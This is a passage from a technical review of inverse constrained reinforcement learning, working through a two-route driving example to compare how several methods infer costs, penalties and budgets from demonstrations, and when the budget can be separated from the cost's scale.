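The first row is the noisy driver with no constraint, whose temperature is 4. An observer who assumes τ = 4 correctly infers a price of zero. One who assumes τ = 1 infers a price of 3, and so a constraint that doesn't exist. The entropy term therefore corrects for mistakes only if the observer has the right temperature. The observer can't determine the temperature from the log of routes, because every pair (τ, λ) with λ = 4 + 1.39τ predicts a share of 20%.

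Noise has a practical advantage: at a given temperature each price leads to one policy, which avoids the scalarisation fallacy that Moskovitz and colleagues describe. A noisy agent with τ = 1 and a price of 5.39 takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. If the price is slightly off, at 5.3, it takes the shortcut on 21%.

### The demonstrator's average becomes the budget

In practice the observer knows neither c nor λ. Baert and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of non-negative features φ(s, a), such as "this is the closed road" or "this cell is red". Write J_φ(π) for the expected discounted totals of the features under policy π. The learned cost is λ · φ(s, a), with one multiplier of at least zero for each feature, so the method returns price and cost already multiplied together. In the notation used here, its Lagrangian is

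L(π, λ) = J_r(π) + τ H(π) + λ · ( J_φ(π_E) − J_φ(π) − α ),

where α is a tolerance. The last term lowers L when J_φ(π) is larger than J_φ(π_E) − α, so the constraint behind it must be

J_φ(π) ≤ J_φ(π_E) − α.

Baert and colleagues (2023) print the inequality in the opposite direction. They limit J_φ(π_E) − J_φ(π) to at most α, which with α = 0 would require the agent to violate at least as often as the demonstrator. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title in *Machine Learning*, which limits the absolute difference to α but keeps the same Lagrangian. Limiting the difference in both directions would need multipliers that can also reward a feature, and the algorithm resets every negative multiplier to zero. The one-sided form above is therefore the one that fits the algorithm.

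In the journal version, Baert and colleagues propose a larger α to allow for imperfect demonstrations, but in their Lagrangian a larger α tightens the constraint. With α = 0.1, the agent in the two-route example may take the shortcut on only 10% of trips, and the price at τ = 1 rises from 5.39 to 6.20. To allow for error, the tolerance has to be added, as in J_φ(π) ≤ J_φ(π_E) + α. This doesn't affect their reported results, because α is zero in all their experiments.

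With α = 0, the agent may not exceed the demonstrator's total on any feature. Since the multipliers are never negative, the same holds for the learned cost c = λ · φ:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E).

This is the soft constraint of the constrained decision problem, with the demonstrator's own average cost as the budget β. Gaurav and colleagues choose β in advance, but here an observer can calculate it from the demonstrations once the cost is known. In the two-route example, β is 0.2 for a shortcut cost of 1. The method thus assumes that any demonstrator who responds to a price uses the full budget. If the constraint isn't binding, the price is zero. For example, at τ = 1 an unconstrained noisy agent takes the shortcut on 98% of trips, so the price is zero for a driver who takes it on 99%.

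Baert and colleagues use α for both the violation budget in their constrained decision problem and the tolerance in their matching constraint. They describe α = 0 as the case of hard constraints, which is true of the budget but not of the tolerance. When the tolerance is zero, the matching constraint bans violations only if the demonstrators never commit any. If a driver takes the closed road on a fifth of trips, the constraint permits the learned policy to do so equally often. The algorithm can therefore learn soft constraints without modification, although Baert and colleagues tested it only on hard constraints and leave soft ones to future work.

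### Learning the price

The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first trains the policy to maximise L for the current multipliers, and then moves the multipliers in the direction that lowers L:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( J_φ(π) − J_φ(π_E) ) ),

where η is a step size. A feature that turns up more often in the agent's behaviour than in the demonstrations becomes more expensive. In the two-route example, with λ = 1 at the start (as in Baert and colleagues' experiments) and η = 1, the agent takes the shortcut on 95% of trips and the demonstrator on 20%, so the first update raises λ to 1.75. The updates stop at 5.39, where the shares agree. L is then 7.30, which is the driver's average reward of 6.80 plus an entropy of 0.50.

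Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, also supports this price. Gleave and Toyer show that, for fixed features and many demonstrations, the update moves the multipliers in the same direction as maximum likelihood. So 5.39 is the price at which a log with 200 shortcuts in 1,000 trips is most probable. With discounting, later choices count for less in this likelihood.

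Baert and colleagues prove convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions and fixed features. For fixed multipliers, repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy leads to the best one. Maximising L over policies gives a convex function of λ, because L is linear in λ for each policy and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the policy also adapts much faster than the multipliers, the two converge together.

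In the two-route example, L has no minimum if the demonstrator never violates. The noisy agent still takes the shortcut with some small probability at any finite price, so each update increases λ and the price keeps rising, though ever more slowly. Baert and colleagues assume that their demonstrations contain no violations, so for a feature that marks only violations, the learned price depends on when training stops. This does little harm if the aim is a policy that avoids the violation, but it matters if the price is meant to measure the reward that the demonstrator gives up.

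In the larger tasks, Baert and colleagues also learn the features. A neural network produces 8 to 64 features for each state and action, each between 0 and 1. Training raises their values on the agent's behaviour and lowers them on the demonstrator's. The network is first trained as an autoencoder, which compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them, so the features start out informative. Capping the features at 1 causes less trouble than in Gaurav and colleagues' method because the multipliers have no upper limit, so the cost can take any scale.

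The convergence proof does not cover learned features, which also make it harder to separate learning a constraint from copying the demonstrator. Suppose the network could single out every state-action pair and all episodes had the same length. The agent could then not choose any pair more often than the demonstrator does, and since both take the same total number of steps, it would have to choose every pair equally often. In the two-route example, limits of 20% on the shortcut and 80% on the detour would force the agent to match the demonstrator's split exactly. A network of limited size is less strict, but it may still assign some cost to harmless actions that the demonstrator merely happened to avoid.

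### Gridworld, robots and traffic

Baert and colleagues generated their demonstrations with agents trained under the true constraints, using 10 to 50 episodes per task. They compared MCE-ICRL with the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, a variant of that method that treats the constraint as a random variable, and an imitation method called GACL, in which a classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Their main measure is the violation rate, the share of time steps that break at least one constraint.

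Causal entropy should matter most in their gridworld, where the environment sometimes ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. The agent loses 1 point per step on the way to a goal and must avoid certain cells. As the probability of random moves grew, MCE-ICRL lost a little reward and violated the constraints slightly more often, while the two methods based on ordinary entropy deteriorated. GACL earned the most reward and violated the constraints most often. A further method, which samples unsafe trajectories and then solves an integer programme, recovered the true constraints perfectly only when there was no randomness. The violation rates, averaged over five training runs, all lie between zero and roughly 10%.

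The five simulated robots have deterministic dynamics. Four of them can move more easily in one direction, which the constraint forbids. The fifth has to balance a pole on the lower-reward side of its track. MCE-ICRL did about as well as the other methods on the Ant robot, and on HalfCheetah, Walker and the pendulum it got more reward with fewer violations. On Swimmer it had the fewest violations, but GACL got more reward. Since ordinary and causal entropy agree in a deterministic environment, these gains must come from something else, such as the learned features or the training method.

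The table gives the results for different temperatures, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot | Reward at τ = 0.0001 | Violation rate, τ = 0.00001 | τ = 0.0001 | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,338 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,085 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Swimmer | 257 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Walker | 1,858 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

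Without initial feature training, the violation rate rises to 0.22 on Swimmer and 0.23 on the pendulum. Rewards are lower on all five robots than at τ = 0.0001, though the differences on Ant and HalfCheetah are within the standard errors.

Baert and colleagues conclude that the temperature needs tuning for each environment. But tuning it by the violation rate requires knowing the true constraint, which the method is supposed to find. The temperatures are also tiny. The Ant agent earns roughly 15 points per step, while a temperature of 0.0001 would add only 0.00014 to the price in the two-route example. At that size, the entropy term mainly breaks ties between equally good policies and does not describe how a human demonstrator errs.

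The violation rate is a poor measure for soft constraints. In the 2023 account, an evaluation episode ends as soon as the agent violates a constraint, so no episode can contain more than one violating step. A rate of 0.11 could mean that every episode ends with a violation at the ninth step, or that 11% of episodes begin with one and the rest have none. An agent that would have violated once counts the same as one that would have gone on violating, so the rate doesn't show whether an agent keeps its average cost within a budget. Ending episodes early also cuts off the reward of agents that violate, which makes cautious agents look better.

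The last test uses the HighD recordings and has two versions, one with a minimum distance to other vehicles and one with a maximum speed. MCE-ICRL beat the other methods by a large margin in both, which Baert and colleagues attribute to unpredictable surrounding traffic. The two rules, which they describe as arbitrary, come from a 2022 benchmark by Liu, Luo and others. Some episodes start with the car already in violation, so even the demonstrator, trained on the true constraint, can't avoid violations entirely.

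This is the closest the experiments come to a soft constraint, because the demonstrator's average cost is above zero, and so is the budget the algorithm derives from it. But the demonstrator didn't choose these violations to gain reward. In the other robot and gridworld tasks, the demonstrators hardly violate the constraints. Baert and colleagues also report that the cost learned for Ant worked for two other simulated agents, again with a hard constraint.

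### A penalty without a budget

Glazier and colleagues' method, MESC-IRL, appeared in two versions, and it sets out to learn soft constraints as penalties. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, start from a nominal reward, which says what the task pays when nothing is off limits. They then apply inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations and take the difference between the two rewards as the penalty:

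penalty(s, a, s′) = nominal reward − inferred reward.

Both rewards are weighted sums of features, so the penalty is too. Its weights change by the agent's feature totals minus the demonstrator's. This is the MCE-ICRL update with α = 0 and without resetting negative values, so the two methods give the same answer on the two-route log. At τ = 1, MESC-IRL infers a reward of 4.61 for the shortcut, which gives a penalty of 5.39.

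The result contains no budget. Glazier and colleagues define the constrained decision problem with one, but then state the agent's goal as minimising the sum of penalties, and their final agent maximises the nominal reward minus the penalty. On the demonstrator's own task, a noisy agent takes the shortcut on 20% of trips whether it has a budget or a penalty, and its behaviour can differ only when the task changes.

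The inferred penalty is in the units of the nominal reward, which Glazier and colleagues present as an advantage because nobody has to choose a scale. But their model fixes the temperature at 1, so the result depends on those units. If the rewards for the two routes were expressed as 100 and 60, in units a tenth the size, the method would infer a penalty of 41.39 from the same log, or 4.14 in the old units.

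Another weakness is that their derivation calculates the probability of an episode with the formula that overrates gambles, even though they describe the method as an adaptation of maximum causal entropy and test it in grids where 10% of actions fail. How much this matters depends on whether the program computes the agent's behaviour with that formula or with the causal policy.

The experiments use grids of 81 cells. A straight move reduces the reward by 4, a diagonal move reduces it by about 5.7, and reaching the goal adds 10. Six randomly chosen cells are constrained, each with a penalty of 50. Accepting that penalty is worthwhile only if it saves more than twelve straight moves, which is rarely possible on a grid this size. Most violations in the demonstrations therefore probably came from failed actions, and the nominally soft constraints worked much like hard ones.

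MESC-IRL made fewer errors as the number of demonstrations grew, up to 100, and it almost never added a constraint that did not exist. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, dropped the count of missed constraints from the evaluation, arguing that no method could find a forbidden cell in a corner that no sensible route goes near. On hard constraints, they found that MESC-IRL did at least as well as an earlier method designed for them.

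The 2021 version also addresses how people weigh a rule against a goal. It combines the nominal and penalised policies using decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention switches between considerations until one option has gathered enough support. On 100 random grids, this combination reached the goal in fewer steps and with fewer violations than a simple weighted average of the two policies. However, all the demonstrations came from computed optimal policies, and Glazier and colleagues left tests with people for later.

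To compare soft constraints with hard ones, MESC-IRL converts each penalty into a number between 0 and 1, which Glazier and colleagues call the probability that the transition is forbidden:

ζ = sigmoid( (penalty − σ) / σ ).

Here σ combines the standard deviations of the nominal and inferred rewards, and the sigmoid is the S-shaped function that Gaurav and colleagues use to cap their cost. A penalty equal to σ gives 50%. A penalty of zero still gives 27%, however many demonstrations the observer has, because the formula doesn't account for the amount of evidence. The percentage therefore ranks penalties by size but doesn't measure how sure the observer should be that a constraint exists.

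## What do Bayesian methods add?

An observer who has watched a thousand trips has better grounds for inferring a constraint than one who has watched ten, even if both arrive at the same price. Bayesian methods measure this difference. They begin with a prior, which gives each candidate constraint a probability before the observer sees any data. They multiply it by the likelihood, the probability that a demonstrator under that constraint would behave as the recordings show. The product, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior:

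P(constraint | demonstrations) ∝ P(constraint) × P(demonstrations | constraint)

The noisily rational model usually supplies the likelihood. In the two-route example, let z be 1 if the shortcut carries a penalty and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ be the size of the penalty. At τ = 1 the driver takes the shortcut with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(zλ − 4)),

and a log with k shortcuts in n trips has the likelihood pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

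Suppose the log contains 98 shortcuts in 100 trips, about as many as a noisy driver without a constraint would take. The observer initially considers z = 0 and z = 1 equally probable and assumes that a penalty, if there is one, could have any size from 0 to 10. The posterior probability of a penalty is 8%. By contrast, Glazier and colleagues' formula gives 27% when the penalty is zero.

The 8% also depends on the prior. If the penalty could have any size from 0 to 100, the figure drops to 0.9%, because most of the prior then lies on large penalties that the log rules out. With 20 shortcuts in 100 trips, the choice of prior no longer matters, because a penalty of 5.39 makes that log about e²⁷² times as probable as no penalty does, a factor no reasonable prior could outweigh.

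Methods that return a single constraint often have an implicit prior too. Liu and colleagues describe the common rule of choosing the smallest set of forbidden state-action pairs that explains the demonstrations. A method that follows this rule subtracts a fixed penalty from the log-likelihood for each pair it forbids. The set with the best score has the highest posterior probability under a prior that multiplies a set's probability by a constant factor for each extra pair. With a penalty of 2, for example, that factor is e⁻², or about 0.14.

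The two approaches differ in how they treat places where the data provide little evidence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a demonstrator makes a long detour around the middle row of a grid. A barrier there explains the detour, while barriers in the top and bottom rows would hardly change the behaviour. The smallest-set rule treats those rows as free. A posterior leaves the probability of barriers there roughly at its prior value, which better reflects the evidence, since the demonstrator had no reason to enter those rows whether or not they were blocked.

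### A walk through the candidates

With 20 features that may or may not be constraints, there are over a million combinations, before any choice of penalties. Bayesian methods therefore draw samples from the posterior. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind, BICRL. Two of them published a successor, PBICRL, and Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, set out its sampler step by step:

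1. Give every feature a random indicator z (constraint or not) and a random penalty λ.
2. Pick one feature at random, and either flip its indicator or add a small random number to its penalty. A setting fixes how often each kind of change occurs.
3. Compute the likelihood of the data under the changed values.
4. If the likelihood has not fallen, keep the change. If it has fallen, keep the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
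5. Repeat many times, and return the most probable combination.

The same steps work with the noisily rational likelihood. In the two-route example with 20 shortcuts in 100 trips, suppose the sampler is at a penalty of 5.39. It accepts a move to 5.6 with probability 70% and a move to 6 with probability 7%. A flip to "no constraint" has probability e⁻²⁷², so in practice it never happens. In the long run, the sampler visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability, and the share of steps with z = 1 estimates the probability of the constraint.

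The indicator lets the sampler leave a feature unconstrained. A penalty of zero would also mean no constraint, but a continuous random walk never lands exactly on zero, so a sampler without indicators gives every feature some penalty.

Step 4 contains no prior, which is equivalent to using a flat prior, where all values are equally probable at the start. An observer with a different prior would multiply the ratio in step 4 by the ratio of the two prior probabilities.

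According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, their Bayesian method, BICRL, can learn from partial trajectories and even from unconnected state-action pairs. It also accepts suboptimal demonstrations and works in stochastic environments. They report that it infers more accurate constraints and produces safer policies than earlier methods. An agent can also use the posterior to request the most informative demonstrations, or to choose a policy that does well under all the plausible constraints.

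The difficulty with Bayesian methods is computing time. A new penalty can change what the demonstrator would do in every state, so a sampler with a noisily rational likelihood has to solve the decision problem again at every step. Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose a hierarchical version, which infers constraints in parts of the domain and then combines them.

### Ranked demonstrations and margins

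PBICRL avoids this work by changing the data. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the likelihood is the probability of that ranking. For demonstrations i and j, let R be the average reward per step, with the penalties subtracted. Then

P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + exp( m − (R_i − R_j) / τ )),

where m is a margin that depends on the two groups. With m = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of noisy comparisons. The observer can calculate R directly from the recording, so no step needs a new policy.

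The margin is there because a plain ranking contains no information about how much better one demonstration is than another. In the two-route example at τ = 1, suppose a person ranks trips by the detour above trips by the shortcut. Each comparison then has the probability

1 / (1 + exp( m + 4 − λ )).

For the ranking to be more likely than not, the penalty must exceed 4 without a margin and 7 with m = 3. The margin therefore raises the inferred penalty, and a larger margin between two groups widens the gap between them.

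But the likelihood never falls as the penalty grows. Sixty trips of each kind give 3,600 comparisons. At λ = 10 and m = 0, the probability that all of them match the ranking is about 1 in 7,400. At λ = 15 it is 94%, and at λ = 20 it is almost 100%. Penalties above 15 therefore fit about equally well, and with a flat prior the sampler can drift upwards without limit. A ranking that cleanly separates the violating demonstrations from the others sets a lower limit on the penalty but no upper limit.

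To set the margins, PBICRL also needs a judgement of how large one gap between groups is relative to another. It tries several sets of margins, infers penalties for each, and keeps the set whose gaps have the specified ratio. The ratio determines the relative severity of two constraints much better than the overall size of their penalties, because doubling both gaps leaves it unchanged.

In the main test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal and has to avoid an orange region, with a penalty of 10, and a red region, with a penalty of 100. Papadimitriou and Brown gave the algorithm 60 demonstrations in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad). Without margins, PBICRL correctly identified the two constrained features and estimated penalties close to the true ones. An older Bayesian method without indicators also put weight on two harmless features. PBICRL's estimates improved further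 when Papadimitriou and Brown specified that the gap between bad and very bad was four times the gap between good and bad. They chose margins of 0 between good and bad, 2.9 between bad and very bad, and 6 between good and very bad. A test with a simulated robot arm and penalties of 20 and 100 had the same design. In both tests the specified ratio matched the true rewards, so neither shows how well the method works with a real person's rough judgement.

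Two further tests compare PBICRL with the fixed-budget method of Gaurav and colleagues. A simulated robot runs forwards and incurs a penalty beyond a certain point on the track, and the algorithm has to find that point.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True position of the limit | 8 | 10 |
| Penalty beyond the limit | 50 | 100 |
| Squared error, fixed-budget method | 69.74 | 103.37 |
| Squared error, PBICRL | 0.07 | 0.20 |
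| Running time, fixed-budget method | 20,650 s | 22,703 s |
| Running time, PBICRL | 3,298 s | 3,165 s |

The fixed-budget method's squared error of 69.74 means it was off by about 8.4, so it placed the limit near the robot's starting point. PBICRL was six to seven times faster, though Papadimitriou and Brown call this an order of magnitude. However, PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations with labels, while the fixed-budget method received 200 good ones, some of which violated the constraint. The labels show directly which side of the limit is bad, which probably explains much of the difference.

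Papadimitriou and Brown call their constraints soft, but what they infer is a fixed penalty.

### A constraint with a confidence level

In continuous tasks, a neural network usually represents the constraint, and a sampler that changes one feature at a time becomes impractical. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and others, 2022) includes a method for this case, VICRL, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution that a network can produce. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues object in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that such methods then use only the average constraint, which may well be looser than the true one. The average also changes little with the number of demonstrations.

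CA-ICRL takes a confidence level as an input and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It works with the feasibility of a trajectory, a number between 0 and 1 interpreted as the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. Since this share is unknown, the method describes it with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, each minus 1, act as counts of feasible and infeasible examples. For a confidence level of 90%, CA-ICRL uses the value that the feasibility has a 90% probability of exceeding.

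Suppose that four demonstrations resemble a trajectory and nothing suggests it is unsafe. The parameters are then 5 and 1, the average feasibility is 0.83, and the 90% value is 0.63. With 49 similar demonstrations, the average is 0.98 and the 90% value is 0.95. More data therefore loosens the constraint at the same confidence level. If the best policy under the inferred constraint earns too little reward, the observer can collect more demonstrations or accept lower confidence.

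Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the constraint, as in the other methods. The constraint step adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable when the cautious value determines what is feasible.

This procedure doesn't compute a posterior in the strict sense. The training objective contains only the cautious value, which can be the same for narrow and wide Beta distributions, so the likelihood can't determine how uncertain the method should be. The uncertainty comes from the design of the network, which compares a trajectory with each demonstration and turns the comparisons into counts. The likelihood is also a version of the whole-episode formula that overrates gambles, even though the tests add random noise to the robots' movements.

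Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots and two driving tasks, with 50 runs of each. At 70% confidence, the violation rate in training fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where every method did poorly. At 80% confidence on the Walker robot, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with more demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both the violations and the reward.

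Comparing a 30% violation rate with a 70% confidence makes sense if each run uses fresh demonstrations. The learned constraint is then too loose in at most 30% of runs, so the average violation rate can't exceed 30%. But a method that forbids far too much would also pass this test, so the result shows that CA-ICRL is cautious enough without showing that its confidence levels are accurate. A more direct check used 500 simulated trajectories, half of them feasible. On four robots, CA-ICRL's feasibility estimates were better calibrated than VICRL's, meaning they were closer to the share of trajectories that were feasible. On the pendulum, the two methods were about equally well calibrated.

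### A posterior over the budget

None of these methods infers a budget. PBICRL infers a penalty for each feature. Subramanian and colleagues class BICRL as a method for hard constraints, where the budget is zero by definition. CA-ICRL has a budget, but its designers set it by hand. They say it is typically slightly above zero because a network's output never reaches exactly 0 or 1. The small budget allows for this numerical limitation and doesn't describe the demonstrators' behavior. In the robot tests, the researchers kept only the runs without violations. The label "soft" doesn't reliably indicate a nonzero budget either. Subramanian and colleagues apply it to VICRL, while Liu and colleagues list the same work among those that often set the budget to zero.

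If the shortcut in the two-route example has a cost of 1, a driver with budget β takes it on a share β of trips. The likelihood of 20 shortcuts in 100 trips is then proportional to β²⁰(1 − β)⁸⁰. With a uniform prior on β from 0 to 1, the posterior is a Beta(21, 81) distribution. Its mean is 0.21, and the budget lies between 0.13 and 0.29 with 95% probability.

The posterior over the budget β does not depend on the temperature τ, unlike a posterior over the penalty. Even a noisy driver uses all of a binding budget, so the share of shortcuts equals β at any τ. The same interval for β corresponds to a penalty of 4.9 to 5.9 at τ = 1 and 7.6 to 11.5 at τ = 4. When the log contains no violations, the posterior still gives an upper limit on β, which is below 0.03 with 95% probability after 100 trips by the detour, but there is no such limit on the penalty.

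The posterior also allows the kind of caution that Subramanian and colleagues want. If an agent must be 95% sure that it violates the constraint no more than the driver would accept, it can use a budget of 0.14, since 95% of the posterior lies above that value. It then earns 6.56 on average, compared with 6.80 at a budget of 0.2.

All of this relies on the decision to give the shortcut a cost of 1. If the cost c is unknown as well, the driver takes the shortcut on a share β/c of trips, and the likelihood is proportional to

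(β/c)²⁰ (1 − β/c)⁸⁰.

Only the ratio of cost to budget affects the likelihood, so the posterior odds between a cost of 1 with a budget of 0.2 and a cost of 5 with a budget of 1 equal the prior odds, whether we observe 100 trips or a million.

Suppose the observer's prior for c is log-uniform from 0.1 to 10 and independent of β/c. The posterior for c then equals the prior, with 95% of it between 0.11 and 8.9. Observing more trips narrows the estimate of β/c to 0.2, but the 95% interval for the budget β still runs from about 0.02 to 1.8.

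Some priors hide the fact that the data determine only the ratio of β to c. If the observer gives c and β independent uniform priors between 0 and 1, unlimited data with a share of 20% raise the average of c from 0.5 to 0.67. This shift comes from the shape of the prior, which puts more probability near β = 0.2c when c is large, and further trips would not narrow the range of c. With a flat prior over all positive scales, the total probability is infinite and no posterior exists, so a sampler would drift along the line β = 0.2c indefinitely. The observer has to fix either the cost of one action or, as Gaurav and colleagues do, the budget.

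## When can the budget be told apart from the scale of the cost?

An observer can rescale the cost and the budget together without affecting the demonstrator's behaviour. The observer can also move costs from one step of an episode to another, raise a budget that the demonstrator doesn't use up, or add part of the reward to the cost. Some of these changes are harmless, but others produce a constraint that is wrong when a road opens or closes.

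### Rescaling and shifting the cost

Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number k leaves the set of allowed policies unchanged, because J_kc(π) = k J_c(π) for every policy. This holds for any reward, any environment and any noise in the demonstrator's choices, so varying them does not help the observer tell the budget apart from the scale of the cost. The multiplier becomes λ/k, which leaves the products λc and λβ unchanged. For example, with a shortcut cost of 5 and a budget of 1, the multiplier is 0.8, so the penalty on the shortcut is still 4 and λβ is still 0.8.

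The next change moves costs in time. Give every state s a potential η(s), which can be any number, and replace c with

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[ η(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. Each step subtracts the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the following step adds it back. Over a whole episode everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

J_c′(π) = J_c(π) + E[ η(s₀) ].

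If episodes end, the end state needs a potential of zero. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's expected total cost shifts by E[η(s₀)], and changing the budget from β to β + E[η(s₀)] allows the same policies. This is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and others described for rewards in 1999.

In the two-route example, a starting potential of 0.3 raises the shortcut's cost from 1 to 1.3, the detour's cost from 0 to 0.3 and the driver's budget from 0.2 to 0.5. The driver can still take the shortcut on 20% of trips. If the observer sets the budget at 0.5 and the network's cost is capped at 1, the network has to learn a cost of 1 for the shortcut and, oddly, 0.375 for the detour. Rescaling and shaping together explain these costs. Multiplying the original costs and budget by 0.625 and adding a starting potential of 0.375 keeps the shortcut's cost at 1, but raises the detour's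 cost to 0.375 and the budget to 0.5.

Shaping can also move the cost of a violation to a different place. Suppose passing a locked gate breaks a rule and costs 1, while driving on the road behind it costs nothing. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 1.11 on the road makes the gate free and gives the road a cost of 1.11, or 1 after discounting. As long as the gate is the only way in, nobody can tell from the driver's behaviour which cost is correct. If the council later opens a legal entrance, the shaped cost wrongly forbids using the road.

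### A budget with room to spare

A driver who takes the shortcut every day has a total cost of 1, and every budget of 1 or more explains this equally well. The constraint isn't binding, so it has had no effect on the log. The observer can't infer the cost function either, because any cost function fits if the budget is at least the driver's total cost under it.

The budget can be inferred when some other policy would earn more reward than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator had budget left over, they could follow that policy in a small share of episodes, raising their average reward while staying within the limit. An optimal demonstrator would already have done so, so their expected total cost must equal the budget, J_c(π_E) = β. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) proves this for single actions, showing that either the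 demonstrator's expected total cost equals the budget or no action they avoid would bring more reward. The observer knows the reward, so they can check whether a higher-reward policy exists.

The argument holds only if the demonstrator is willing to randomise. A driver with a budget of 0.2 who insists on the same route every day takes the detour, leaving the budget unused. An observer who assumes that the budget is used up would wrongly infer that the shortcut is banned. For this driver, the log shows only that β is at least 0 and below 1, because a budget of 1 would allow the shortcut every day.

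Noise in a driver's choices can make it unclear whether the budget is binding. Suppose a driver takes the shortcut on 73% of trips. If the temperature is 1, an unconstrained driver would take it on 98% of trips, so the constraint must be binding and the budget is 0.73. If the temperature is 4, an unconstrained driver would also take it on 73% of trips, so the budget could be anything from 0.73 upwards.

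### The reward inside the cost

Now add κ times the reward to the cost, where κ is a positive number, and raise the budget by κ times the reward that the demonstrator earns:

c′ = c + κr, β′ = β + κ J_r(π_E).

The demonstrator's policy π_E still meets the budget. Any policy π that earns more than J_r(π_E) must have J_c(π) > β, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. Its new total J_c(π) + κ J_r(π) therefore exceeds β′, so the new constraint also rules it out, and the demonstrator remains optimal for every κ.

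The price changes to λ′ = λ / (1 + λκ). With this price,

r − λ′c′ = (r − λc) / (1 + λκ),

which is the old combination of reward and penalty in smaller units, so the same policies maximise it.

With only two routes, this substitute is the original constraint with its costs and budget rescaled and shifted. For κ = 1, the shortcut costs 11, the detour costs 6 and the budget is 0.2 + 6.8 = 7. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 5 recovers the original costs of 1 and 0 and the original budget of 0.2. The price is 4/5, which matches the formula.

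The difference appears when a third road opens that gives a reward of 8 and breaks no rule. Under the true cost, the driver takes the shortcut on 20% of trips and the new road on the rest, for an average reward of 8.4. Under the substitute, the new road has a cost of 8, above the budget of 7, so an agent can do no better than alternate between the new road and the detour, for an average reward of 7. The table shows other values of κ, with each cost shifted and rescaled so that the shortcut costs 1, the detour costs 0 and the budget is 0.2.

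| Reward mixed into the cost | Cost of the harmless third road | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (true cost) | 0 | 8.40 |
| κ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 8.13 |
| κ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.60 |
| κ = 1 | 0.40 | 7.00 |
| reward alone | 0.50 | 6.80 |

The last row is the limit as κ grows without bound, where the reward outweighs the cost and the constraint becomes "earn no more than the demonstrator did". Gaurav and colleagues use this cost in their convergence proof. An agent that uses it on a new road network can never earn more than 6.8, even if legal roads there offer more.

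The error can also make the agent less safe. Suppose the third road was open while the observer recorded the driver, who therefore earned 8.4. With κ = 1, the substitute budget is 8.6. If roadworks then close the third road, the true budget still limits the shortcut to 20% of trips. But the substitute budget only requires 11p + 6(1 − p) ≤ 8.6, where p is the share of trips on the shortcut, so an agent would take the shortcut on 52% of trips.

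When the third road opens later, the log contains no trips on it, so its estimated cost depends entirely on how the learned cost function generalizes. A network that receives travel time as an input could well learn something like c + κr, because travel time is most of the reward.

### Every cost that fits a perfect optimiser

For a demonstrator who optimises perfectly under a binding constraint, a single equation describes all these freedoms. The demonstrator is optimal when, at some price λ, no change of action would raise the expected total of r − λc. Let V(s) be that total from state s under the demonstrator's policy. Taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator falls short of V(s) by some gap e(s, a). The gap is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and at least zero for the others. Rearranging gives

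λ c(s, a) = r(s, a) − V(s) + γ E[ V(s′) ] + e(s, a).

Conversely, any λ > 0, any function V and any such gaps give a cost under which the demonstrator is optimal, as long as the cost isn't negative. The budget is then J_c(π_E). Changing λ changes the scale, and changing V is potential shaping. Mixing in the reward divides all the gaps by 1 + λκ, which is only one of many ways to change them.

The gaps are a serious problem because the log may not determine them. In the version with three open roads, the driver never takes the detour, because the third road is also legal and has a higher reward. The detour's gap is 2 if the detour has zero cost and could be 20 if it is strictly forbidden, but the log would be the same in both cases.

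Instead of searching for one answer, Yue and colleagues aim to recover the whole set of costs that explain the demonstrator, which they call the feasible cost set. They keep it small by requiring as few costly actions as possible. Their conditions compare each action with the demonstrator's policy in two ways, by how much more reward it brings and by how much more cost:

- for an action that the demonstrator takes, the expected cost equals that of the policy as a whole;
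- for an action that the demonstrator avoids although it would bring more reward, the expected cost is higher;
- for an action that the demonstrator avoids and that would bring no more reward, the expected cost is no higher.

They then show that every such cost has the form

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) A(s, a) + V_c(s) − γ E[ V_c(s′) ].

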